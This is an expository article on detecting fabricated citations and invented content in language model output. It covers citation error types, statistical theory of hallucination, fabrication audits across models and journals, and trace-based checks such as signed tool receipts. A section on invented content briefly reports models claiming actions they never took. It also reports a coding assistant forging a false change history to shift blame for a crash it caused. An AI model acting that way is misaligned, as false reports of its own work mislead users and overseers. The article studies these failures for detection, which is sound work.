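# Detecting fabricated citations and fabricated content in language model output that makes no tool call

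## What fabrication without a tool call means

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text to write by predicting what comes next. When a user asks one for sources, it will usually supply some, with authors, titles and years in the right places, but some of those sources may never have existed. Researchers call this hallucination. *HalluWorld* (2026) recounts that early work on the problem mostly compared a model's text with a given source, and that the term later widened to cover fluent text that is false. Fabrication is hallucination in which the model invents something specific, such as a paper, a quotation or a number, and presents it as fact.

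How to detect a fabrication depends a good deal on how the model produced the answer. For example, a user might ask for three references on operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources.

A tool call is a structured request that a model writes in a format outside software recognises. For example, a model might request a search of a library catalogue before writing a list of titles. The software runs the search and adds the returned records to the model's input. It also logs the request and the results in a tool trace. Anyone who doubts the list can compare it with the trace, and a title that appears in none of the returned records is suspect.

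In the other exchange, the model writes the list without calling a tool. It relies only on parametric memory, which is what it can produce from its trained weights alone. The weights are numbers, and nobody can read a bibliography from them. A model can often reproduce a title that occurred many times in its training text, but it can just as fluently produce a title that only resembles such titles. The tool trace is empty whether the three references are correct or invented, so comparing the list with the trace can't show which they are.

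The list from memory might include these two entries:

- Real: Frederick S. Hillier and Gerald J. Lieberman, *Introduction to Operations Research*.
- Invented: Frederick S. Hillier and Gerald J. Lieberman, *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*.

A language model produced the invented entry. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, got the title from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. They then asked GPT-4 in three separate queries who wrote it, and each time GPT-4 named the real textbook's authors. A useful detector has to tell these two entries apart, and it can't do so from their form.

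The distinction between the two exchanges is less clear in practice than in the example. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model with a database connection may still corrupt the records while processing them. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines calls that run but return nothing usable, after which some models supply a value anyway. A tool request in the model's output may also never run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) looked at 469 faulty runs by proprietary models in which no tool call took place. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same stretch of text, and the surrounding software accepted the answer and ended the session before running the request. A request therefore counts as a tool call only if something outside the model executed it.

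### Faulty citations

A reference gives a title, authors, journal or conference, and year, and often an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code that links to the publication's page. Faulty citations differ in how many of these details belong to one real work.

One extreme is a citation to a work that does not exist. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, gives the example of an article on "avatar-based interaction in virtual environments" by John Smith and Jane Doe, attributed to a real journal. It comes from a set of 100 faulty citations that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 as total fabrications and 27 as blends of true and false details. Four more had a working identifier that led to a different paper, two contained unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname",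 and the main fault in the last was a plausible title that belongs to no real work. These shares are rough because one person classified the citations by the fault a reviewer would notice first, and every citation also had a secondary fault.

A citation that a model assembles from real parts is far more deceptive. The invented operations research book, for example, has real authors and a real title with three words added. Agrawal and colleagues call such titles mashups. Their example is "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing", which a model could have combined from an existing title about grid computing and another about access control in the cloud. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the same pattern in other citation fields, such as a respected venue paired with a title absent from its index, or surnames from the right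 discipline listed as co-authors who never wrote together. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder had already noticed real names on fictitious titles in an early study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each field passes when checked alone and only the combination fails, so a checker has to test the fields together.

The term "fabricated citation" covers both wholly invented and assembled citations, which point to works that do not exist.

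A citation can also name a real work and get its details wrong. Ansari's set includes a citation of MuSR, a real paper on testing multi-step reasoning, that omits two of its authors, adds someone who didn't write it, and gives the wrong conference and year. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured which details models get wrong. They removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Of the 7,581 answers that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, 97.1% had the journal right and 95.8% the year. Among the answers whose author lists they could score, only 51.7% had the list right. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically correct and the model had invented the rest.

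*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) mainly distinguishes papers that do not exist from real papers with corrupted details. This matters to editors, who can correct a wrong author list but have to remove a citation to a work that does not exist. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, use finer categories, with separate codes for errors in the title, authors, venue, year, identifier and minor fields such as page numbers. They also include a middle class for cases that public records cannot settle, such as an author's nickname, a transliterated name or a blog post that no bibliographic index covers. A detector that can only label citations "real" or "fake" will misclassify some of these cases.

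Identifiers deserve particular distrust. In one answer that Topaz and colleagues collected, the exact title of a published cardiovascular study appeared with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. A working link doesn't confirm a citation until someone reads the page it opens.

Finally, a citation can be correct in every field and still fail to support the sentence it follows. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model claims that SimpleQA, a well-known set of factual test questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists and its details are right, but according to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues scored the reference and the content separately and found that content failures were much more common. A catalogue search will not find these failures because it only confirms the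 reference, so a person or a program has to read the source.

### Invented content with no citation attached

Fabricated content is the wider category and covers any invented detail that the output presents as fact. A model might, for example, attribute an invented quotation to a living economist, make up a statistic about nurses, invent a company turnaround that illustrates the user's point, or give a date for a conference that never met. Without a reference, the checker has no record to look up and must first work out which parts of the answer make checkable claims.

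Some of the clearest cases come from programming help. Fan and colleagues count commands to install software packages nobody has published, such as pandas-pro, named after the real package pandas. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) draws on logs of real conversations with chatbots that had no tools. One user pasted in a table and asked for correlations. The model wrote a program to compute them, then listed the coefficients and significance values the program would supposedly output, although it had never run. Another user asked which of eleven numbers add up to 389 and got a script followed by an "Output" block whose answers included 6 and 14, neither of which was on the user's list.

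In the same logs, models also claim actions they never took. After a user supplied a link, one model offered "key points from the linked website", but they described a different method from the one on the page. Another said it had tested its code against a website. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) distinguishes merely making such a claim from forging evidence for it, such as fake terminal logs. In one incident, a coding assistant caused a crash, then produced a false history of code changes that shifted the blame elsewhere.

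Claims of action are the only claims in this category that an empty trace can disprove. If the trace is complete and shows no program running, then "I ran the tests" is false, but the same trace can't show whether a cited book exists.

### Truth, grounding and intent

People tend to confuse three questions about a suspicious statement: whether it is true, whether it is based on anything the model saw in training or in the conversation, and whether the model intended to mislead.

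A statement is true if it matches the world and grounded if it matches the model's inputs. Fan and colleagues distinguish grounding in documents in the current context from grounding in knowledge stored in the model's parameters during training. A grounded statement can be false. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of the false claim that people use only 10% of their brains. If the training text presents it as fact, a model that repeats it is grounded. A statement can also be true but ungrounded, as when a model makes up a title that happens to exist but was absent from its training data. Agrawal and colleagues found such lucky guesses to be rare.

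Ansari reports that one fabricated citation in the NeurIPS set, to a computer vision paper called "Neuralrgb-d", had already appeared in the reference list of an early version of another preprint. Later versions of that preprint corrected it. Ansari thinks a model probably learned the false reference from the early version, but this is hard to establish because a person copying the reference by hand would leave the same evidence. If a model did learn it there, the citation was grounded even though the paper did not exist, and a detector that measures how familiar a title is to the model would probably have missed it.

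Nobody outside the developer can test grounding directly, because the test requires the training data. For references, an exact web search for the title is a decent substitute. Publishers put titles on the web and models train on web text, so a title that the search cannot find was probably not in the training data either. Agrawal and colleagues propose references as the fruit fly of hallucination research because truth and grounding nearly coincide for a reference, and a search approximates both. The search becomes less reliable as fabricated titles are reported online. For example, a search for *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* may now return the paper that identified it as fabricated. There is no equally easy test for a quotation or a statistic.

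Intent is even harder to determine. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has studied lying, defined as generating statements the model believes to be false, and describes an honest model as one whose text is truthful to the best of its knowledge. By that standard, an honest model could still name a book that does not exist if it believed the book was real. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) considered limiting their audit of deceptive answers to intentional falsehoods but decided against it because a transcript alone does not reveal intent. They score what the text misrepresents, regardless of motive. That seems right for fabricated citations too, because an invented textbook reads the same whether or not the model meant to deceive. Any claim about motive would need other evidence, such as the model's internal activations.

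Most detectors test either truth or grounding. Searching outside databases tests whether a cited work exists, but not how the model arrived at the citation. Methods that ask the model the same question repeatedly, ask for its confidence, or read its activations mainly test whether the answer rests on stable knowledge. A falsehood repeated often enough in the training text can pass all three of these methods.

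### How to read a detector's results

Take a list of 100 references, 20 of them invented, and a detector that flags 24.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Real | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The detector catches 16 of the 20 invented references, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of real references it wrongly flags, is 8 of 80, or 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged references that are invented, is 16 of 24, or 67%.

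A detector's precision depends heavily on how many of the references it checks are invented. Suppose a detector catches 80% of invented references and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. In a list of 1,000 references of which 20 are invented, it catches 16 but also flags 98 of the 980 real ones, so its precision is only 14%. Precision measured on a list with many fabrications is therefore a poor estimate of precision on an ordinary bibliography.

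Someone who wants a clean reading list will care more about the 76 references that passed the filter, of which four, or about 5%, are invented. Agrawal and colleagues call this share the false discovery rate. They plot it against the fraction of references that the filter keeps, because a stricter filter usually removes real works along with invented ones.

Many detectors give each reference a score, and the user flags those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more invented references but also raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve that plots this trade-off) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen invented reference scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 100 references make 1,600 such pairs. A detector that gives only a yes or no, like the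 one in the table, puts 1,152 of them in the right order and ties on 416. With ties counted as half, its AUC is 0.85. Its AUC would also be 0.85 on the list of 1,000, where six out of seven flags are wrong.

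## Why models fabricate, and how often

The rate at which models invent references varies widely, and a detector's precision varies with it. When researchers asked 26 models for biomedical references from memory in 2026, one model invented them about 10% of the time and another 98%. The rate depends partly on how developers train models and partly on what users ask for.

### How prediction produces a reference

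A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, and software picks one, usually a likely one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in the training text. The result is a base model.

The model could have invented the operations research textbook by choosing one plausible continuation after another. In a list of books on the subject, "Operations Research" is very likely to follow "Introduction to". The real title ends there, but many textbook titles continue with "and", so that word still has some probability. If the model picks "and", "Decision Making" is a sensible way to finish. When the user then asks who wrote the book, the most likely names are those that usually appear with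 "Introduction to Operations Research". Each step is reasonable given the one before, but no step checks the finished title against a catalogue.

Models learn the form of a reference much more easily than its content. Every reference in the training text shows how authors, title and year fit together, but a model has to learn who wrote each work separately.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the made-up sentence "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday" to explain why good prediction does not guarantee truth. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. But a model that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences of this kind will mostly describe lunches that never happened.

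Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the errors to the goal of matching the training text. A model that writes one word at a time may begin a sentence that has no true ending, but they argue that the word-by-word procedure adds no errors of its own, at least if one ignores limits on computation, because one can rewrite any set of probabilities for whole documents as probabilities for the next word.

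### Facts that occur only once

Suppose the training text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give another celebrity's, and the last two give the birthdays of two people who appear nowhere else. Two statements in ten concern someone who occurs once, so the singleton rate is 20%. (The rate counts statements. Counting people instead would give two in four, or 50%.)

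In a large sample, the singleton rate, or the share of items that occur exactly once, approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Alan Turing devised this estimator, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, about a fifth of further birthday statements would concern people absent from the training text. A model can't infer those birthdays from the rest of the text, because no rule predicts a birthday, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that imitates the text closely will still state birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as the text does, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

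This argument assumes that a model is calibrated in how often it generates a statement, whereas calibration normally concerns stated confidence. If a calibrated model generates each statement in a group with a probability of one in a million, those statements on average each make up one in a million of real text. Kalai and colleagues need only a weaker condition. They take all the responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and define δ as the difference between the model's total probability for them and their total share of the training distribution. If δ were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, so pretraining should leave δ small. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 fit this, though they come from multiple-choice questions. The base model's confidence matched its accuracy well, and the match got worse after reinforcement learning.

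The theorem of Kalai and colleagues then gives a lower bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N the number of training examples, and W the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays (W = 364), with a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration (δ = 0) and 100 million training examples, the second term is 0.5% and the third is 1.5%, so the model must be wrong at least 18.0% of the time. With one million examples, the third term grows to 11.8% and the minimum error rate falls to 7.7%. With 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90%, so the bound is negative and tells us nothing about the error rate. A companion result shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% with 100 million examples, so the bound is quite tight when N is large.

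The proof turns the text generator into a classifier. Mix true statements half and half with false ones, drawing the true ones as often as they occur in the training text and the false ones at random. Label a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false statements. This classifier can go wrong in two ways:

- It may accept false statements. If it accepts a tenth of them, each has a probability above 1/F, so the model generates one of them more than a tenth of the time.
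- It may reject true statements. If these make up a tenth of the training text, a calibrated model also puts a tenth of its own probability on statements below the threshold. True statements can hold very little of it, because there are few of them and each has at most 1/F. Nearly all of it goes to false ones.

Each kind of statement makes up half of the mix, so adding the two gives an error rate about twice the classifier's. No classifier can tell the right birthday from a wrong one for people who don't appear in the training text, so the model can't either.

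Kalai and Vempala's original version, which had no questions and no "I don't know" answers, rests on four assumptions. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, restate them as follows:

1. Each training document contains one statement.
2. The training text contains only true statements.
3. False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
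4. All unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability.

Real training text breaks the second assumption because it contains errors, and a model that repeats them produces more falsehoods. The fourth assumption has two parts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the second part, the bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually becomes uninformative. The first part fails in science, where existing knowledge makes some unseen statements more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore allow for a band of plausible candidates. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model that makes statements from this band should produce one discovery for every falsehood. In their experiments on materials and gene regulation, models trained on more once-seen facts made more correct new predictions, so the statistic that predicts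 falsehoods also predicts some successes.

The formula can't reliably predict a real model's error rate. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, considered treating the original bound as an equality, but the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They kept only the qualitative relationship between facts seen only once, miscalibration and hallucination.

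### Why references are a poor fit

Kalai and Vempala do not think their theorem explains invented references. They argue that a publication rarely appears only once, because authors list it on their CVs, institutions announce it and several competing indexes include it. Only very recent papers should appear just once. They conclude that inventing titles is not statistically necessary, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model's weights must store a great deal besides bibliographies.

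So the best-known statistical account of hallucination covers facts such as birthdays and what someone ate for lunch, but largely leaves out fabricated citations, which made the problem famous. It may still apply to parts of a reference. Citations often shorten a long author list to the first name and "et al.", so the other authors' names probably occur less often than the title. That would fit the references Topaz and colleagues found in which invented co-authors followed a correct first author.

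The theorem is also about base models, whereas users mostly talk to models that developers have trained further. Kalai and colleagues reject the popular claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would be badly miscalibrated in their sense. In the birthday example with 100 million training examples, an error rate of zero requires δ to be at least 18%. Further training could push a model in that direction, but most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", while a guess has a chance of earning some.

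### Rates for references written from memory

The early figures are now dated. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that Walters and Wilder checked 636 references and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. It also cites a later study in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

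*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* audited ten models, mostly small or mid-tier and all without search, on about a hundred topics from structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. For each topic, one prompt requested the most influential papers and another requested recent advances, and each prompt ran three times. Software compared 69,557 citations with three databases and scored each match from 0 to 100 on title, authors and year. The headline rates count every citation scoring below 80 as a hallucination.

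| Model | Share scoring below 80 | Share scoring below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

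The right-hand column is probably closer to the truth. In a validation check, a model with web search classified 71 of 75 citations that had scored between 65 and 79 as real works, along with 8 of 75 that had scored lower. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 65 cuts the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, so more than half of the "hallucinations" in the headline figures are probably real papers with faulty details.

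At either threshold, GPT-5-mini did much better than the older GPT-4o-mini, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse than Haiku 3.5. The larger model did better than the smaller one in both the Llama 4 and GPT-5 pairs. At the stricter threshold, the rate varied by field from 26.6% in AI to 50.1% in structural engineering, whose literature is mostly behind paywalls and probably scarcer in training data.

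All ten models fabricated citations more often for recent papers than for classics, with overall rates of 74.1% and 55.0%. This is plausible, because recent papers have had less time to accumulate mentions. But the average over all citations is only 41.7%, which is puzzling because an average can't be lower than both of its parts. The audit also included prompts that asked models to choose papers from a supplied list, and the total may include those citations, which would lower the average. If so, the rates in the table understate how often these models invent references from memory.

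The audit offers weak evidence for its claim that fabrication is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic". The claim rests on a control condition in which models explained the same topics and produced no citations in 3,030 responses. But the control prompt told them not to cite any papers, so the result mainly shows that they followed the instruction. The main prompt was also flawed, because it asked for at least eight papers while telling the model to cite only papers it was confident existed. A model that can recall only five has to disobey one of the two instructions.

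Topaz and colleagues, who had models supply the reference missing from a biomedical passage, set a harder task and tested a wider range of models, with release dates from March 2023 to May 2026. In 50 of the 69 passages, the original reference was itself a known fabrication, and the other 19 served as controls. The team searched four indexes for every title and reviewed the near-matches by hand. Of 24,518 responses:

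- 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper.
- 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, although only about half of these also had the journal, year and authors right.
- 12.0% named a real paper, but no identifier led to it.
- 1.7% declined to give a reference.

Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field. For the five models from 2026, 31.8% of responses were correct in every field and 35.3% were fabricated.

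A model can have a low fabrication rate because it recalls the literature accurately or because it often declines to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time and fabricated 21.3% of the answers it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and fabricated 13.0% of the time. It named a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% of responses, but got every detail right in only 19.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 named real papers about as often (77.6%) and got every detail right in 54.6% of responses, the best result of any model, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.5. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated 98.4% of the time and never produced a real paper with a working identifier.

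Fabrication rates also varied with model size within each developer's range. Whether the developer had released the weights did not matter. For example, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 fabricated less often than 10 of the 15 proprietary models. The pooled rate of 55.4% therefore depends heavily on which models the team included. Passages that once carried a fabricated reference may have no obvious real paper to cite, but adjusting for the mix of passages did not materially change the results.

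The models rarely repeated the fabricated reference in the printed passage. The titles they generated had an average similarity of 0.34 to the fabricated title, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers almost never matched. Topaz and colleagues consider this consistent with models inventing new references rather than copying false ones from the literature.

References that a model produces from memory differ from human ones even when the works are real. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* (ICLR 2026), Mobini, Holst and colleagues gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. They then built networks showing which works cite one another. A classifier given just the shape of these networks could tell GPT-4o's lists from the human ones with only 61% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It was 90% accurate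 at telling human lists from lists of random papers in the same field. A more elaborate classifier that also used numerical representations of the titles' meaning could tell GPT-4o's lists from human ones with 93% accuracy.

This comparison seems to cover only references that the team could match in a database, so it is about which real works a model picks and offers little evidence about invention. It is still a reason to be wary of judging a bibliography by its general plausibility, because the works in a list generated from memory relate to one another much as they do in a human one. Dates and citation counts can help identify such a list. About 6% of GPT-4o's suggestions were papers that appeared after the paper supposedly citing them. In the ten-model audit, the median real reference had at least 359 citations for every model, against 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. One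 would expect this if models mostly reproduce works that are mentioned often in their training text.

### Fabricated references in published papers

Some invented references get past authors, reviewers and editors. Topaz's group searched for them in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and reported the results in a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) that the team checked 97.1 million references in papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000.

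The total hides a steep rise. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference:

| Period | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Most of the affected papers (2,564) had only one or two fabricated references. In one of the worst cases, a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, and all 18 were specific to the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. The team put its software's precision at 91%. If that applies to the final count, several hundred of the 4,046 references counted as fabricated are real works.

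A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports far larger numbers. It estimates that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 across arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central combined, though people sometimes quote this as a figure for arXiv alone. The team searched for the titles of 111 million references in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of odd formatting or poor indexing, so the team used the failure rate from before language models were widely used as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucination. Their data ended in August 2025, so they estimated the annual total by assuming that the trend continued to December.

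| Collection | Estimated share of references in August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two audits and notes that they are similar in size. Their results for PubMed Central differ greatly, however. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many fabricated references there in one month as Topaz's group found in three years. Much of the gap must come from method. Topaz's group started from the identifier printed with each reference and applied a series of filters to avoid false accusations, so it probably missed many fabrications, especially those without an identifier. Zhao and colleagues cannot say which individual references are false, and anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022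 would inflate their estimate. On the other hand, they accept a title as real if several papers cite it, so they miss any fabrication that has already spread. The true number probably lies between the two, and both audits found that it has risen sharply.

Smaller audits in computing found the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found hallucinated references in 20 papers at the ACL family of language-processing conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers, or 2.59%, in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 such references in computing education research, all in recent papers. The field's main conference had 3 in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026.

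None of these counts can show whether a model produced a reference, or which model did. Topaz's group names paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in journal indexing as other possible contributors to the rise. Zhao and colleagues found that fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more unmatched references. This is better evidence that language models are involved, but it is a correlation and does not identify a model.

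It is also unknown how many invented references authors removed. If one model invents 20% of its references and its users catch 95% of those, while another invents 1% and nobody checks, roughly the same share of invented references reaches print. Later screening catches only some of them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations pass arXiv's moderators, and 85.3% of those they traced from bioRxiv preprints were still in the journal version.

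A published reference also doesn't show whether the model had a search tool. In both audits, the steep rise starts around mid-2024, well after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Topaz's group attributes the delay to the time journals take to publish. Publication time can't fully explain it, because preprints on arXiv appear within days and show a similar delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which assemble citations from live web pages, may have contributed. If they are right, some of the fabricated references in print come from sessions with tool calls, and the counts are weak evidence of how often models fabricate without them.

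### Facts other than references

Zhao and colleagues expect fabrication to be more common and harder to detect in policy memos and clinical notes than in science, where much of the literature is indexed. In the HalluHard results, invented content was much more common than invented references, which is consistent with this expectation.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout each gave a different title and year, all wrong, and two also named the wrong university. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3, again without web search, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in the right season.

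These are arbitrary facts of the kind the singleton argument describes. Other errors, such as miscounting letters, have different causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the correct answer is 1. Searching would not have helped, because the question already contains the letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, counts such letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's failure to a poor model for the task.

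## Checking output against the record of tool calls

A trace check compares a model's answer with the log of its tool calls. It can run in milliseconds, and it catches many fabrications if the log contains something relevant to the claim being checked.

### Signed receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that issues a receipt for each tool call. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find emails from Alice, and the mailbox holds three.

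1. The model requests an email search. The runtime, which is the software hosting the model, runs the search and gets three messages.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with a unique number, the tool's name, the time, the number of results (3) and a few extracted facts, such as senders and subject lines. It adds hashes of the search terms and of the raw result. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The runtime then signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
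3. The model receives the raw result and the receipt number, along with an instruction to tag every factual claim in its answer. It writes "Alice sent you five emails" and tags this as direct tool output from that receipt.
4. Checking software looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares five with three.
5. The user gets the answer with a trust level attached, which in this case is a warning.

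The tags follow the sources of knowledge in Nyāya, a school of classical Indian philosophy, and each tag requires a different check. For an inference, such as "Alice seems worried about the deadline", the software checks only that the emails behind it exist. If the model claims to have found nothing, the receipt must show zero results. If it cites a website, a receipt must show that a page from that site was fetched. A claim with no tool evidence gets the tag "ungrounded", and the software marks it as unverifiable.

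Looking up a receipt number shows whether the model made it up, even without a signature, because the runtime keeps the receipts where the model can't write to them. The signature protects stored receipts from later tampering, but in the format that Basu prints, it covers the hashes and not the result count or the extracted facts, which the software compares with the answer. An auditor who suspected tampering would have to extract the count and facts again from the raw output.

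Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scripted scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 contained no error, and the rest covered six kinds of error, with 200 scenarios for each.

| Planted error | What gives it away | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Call that never happened | The receipt number does not exist | 94.2% |
| False claim that nothing turned up | The receipt lists results | 91.3% |
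| Wrong fact | An extracted fact differs | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | The result count differs | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | The claim goes beyond the extracted facts | 82.3% |
| Web source the agent never fetched | No receipt, or the page doesn't match | 78.4% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but this doesn't fit the table. Each kind of error has the same number of cases, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates, 87.2%. None of the six corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 200, so it is best to treat them all as approximate. Two thirds of the scenarios contained an error, far more than one would hope for in practice. If only one response in twenty contained an error, nearly half of the warnings would be false alarms at these rates.

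A bigger problem is that Basu made the errors by editing correct answers, such as by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". A check that compares counts will do well on altered counts. But models also paraphrase tool results in misleading ways, which may leave every count and name intact. Basu acknowledges that a receipt may not capture this.

NabaOS also relies on the model to tag its own claims. Claude models did this in about 92% of responses, GPT-4 in 88% and open-weight models in 85%. The system treats any response without tags as entirely ungrounded. Even without tags, it can catch invented receipt numbers, wrong counts and false claims of absence. But if a model tagged its inferences as tool output, more of them would pass the check.

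Finally, a receipt shows what a tool returned, which may be wrong. About 1.3% of the claims that NabaOS rated "fully verified" were false, mostly because the tool's data contained an error.

### Rules, monitors and validators

Other trace checks do without the model's tags. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules about traces in a version of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One such rule could require that every search eventually leads to a citation. Their rule for grounding is:

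for every e in ent(a), e is in out(τ)

The check extracts the identifiers, file paths and numbers from the answer and looks for each one in the tool outputs recorded in the trace. The answer passes if every item appears in at least one output.

They tried the rule on questions about where 16 Python projects define a given function or class. The models had tools for listing directories and reading files. The table shows the share of each model's answers in each category under an ordinary prompt.

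| Model | Correct, passed | Correct, flagged | Incorrect, passed | Incorrect, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4% | 7.5% | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% | 49.7% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 48.8% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

The rule flagged every answer from Qwen3.5-397B, and about half of those answers were correct, so the flags didn't help identify the wrong ones. It did worse than guessing on Qwen3.5-9B, flagging 69% of the correct answers and only 46% of the incorrect ones.

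Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often take a shortcut and answer from memory. Accuracy fell from 52% on popular projects to 24% on obscure ones, which is consistent with this, though popular projects also differ in size and complexity. The rule did badly here as a test of whether answers were true, but it does test whether an agent followed a procedure. In a clinic or an audit, an unsupported answer may be unacceptable even when it is right.

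The rule also passes any answer that names nothing, because it has nothing to check. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, more answers passed, but for the two larger models most of the additional passes were refusals. An answer can also pass by naming only things that the tools returned, even if it connects them wrongly. A language model that judged whether the trace supported every claim accepted 6.4% of the answers, while the rule accepted 20.9%.

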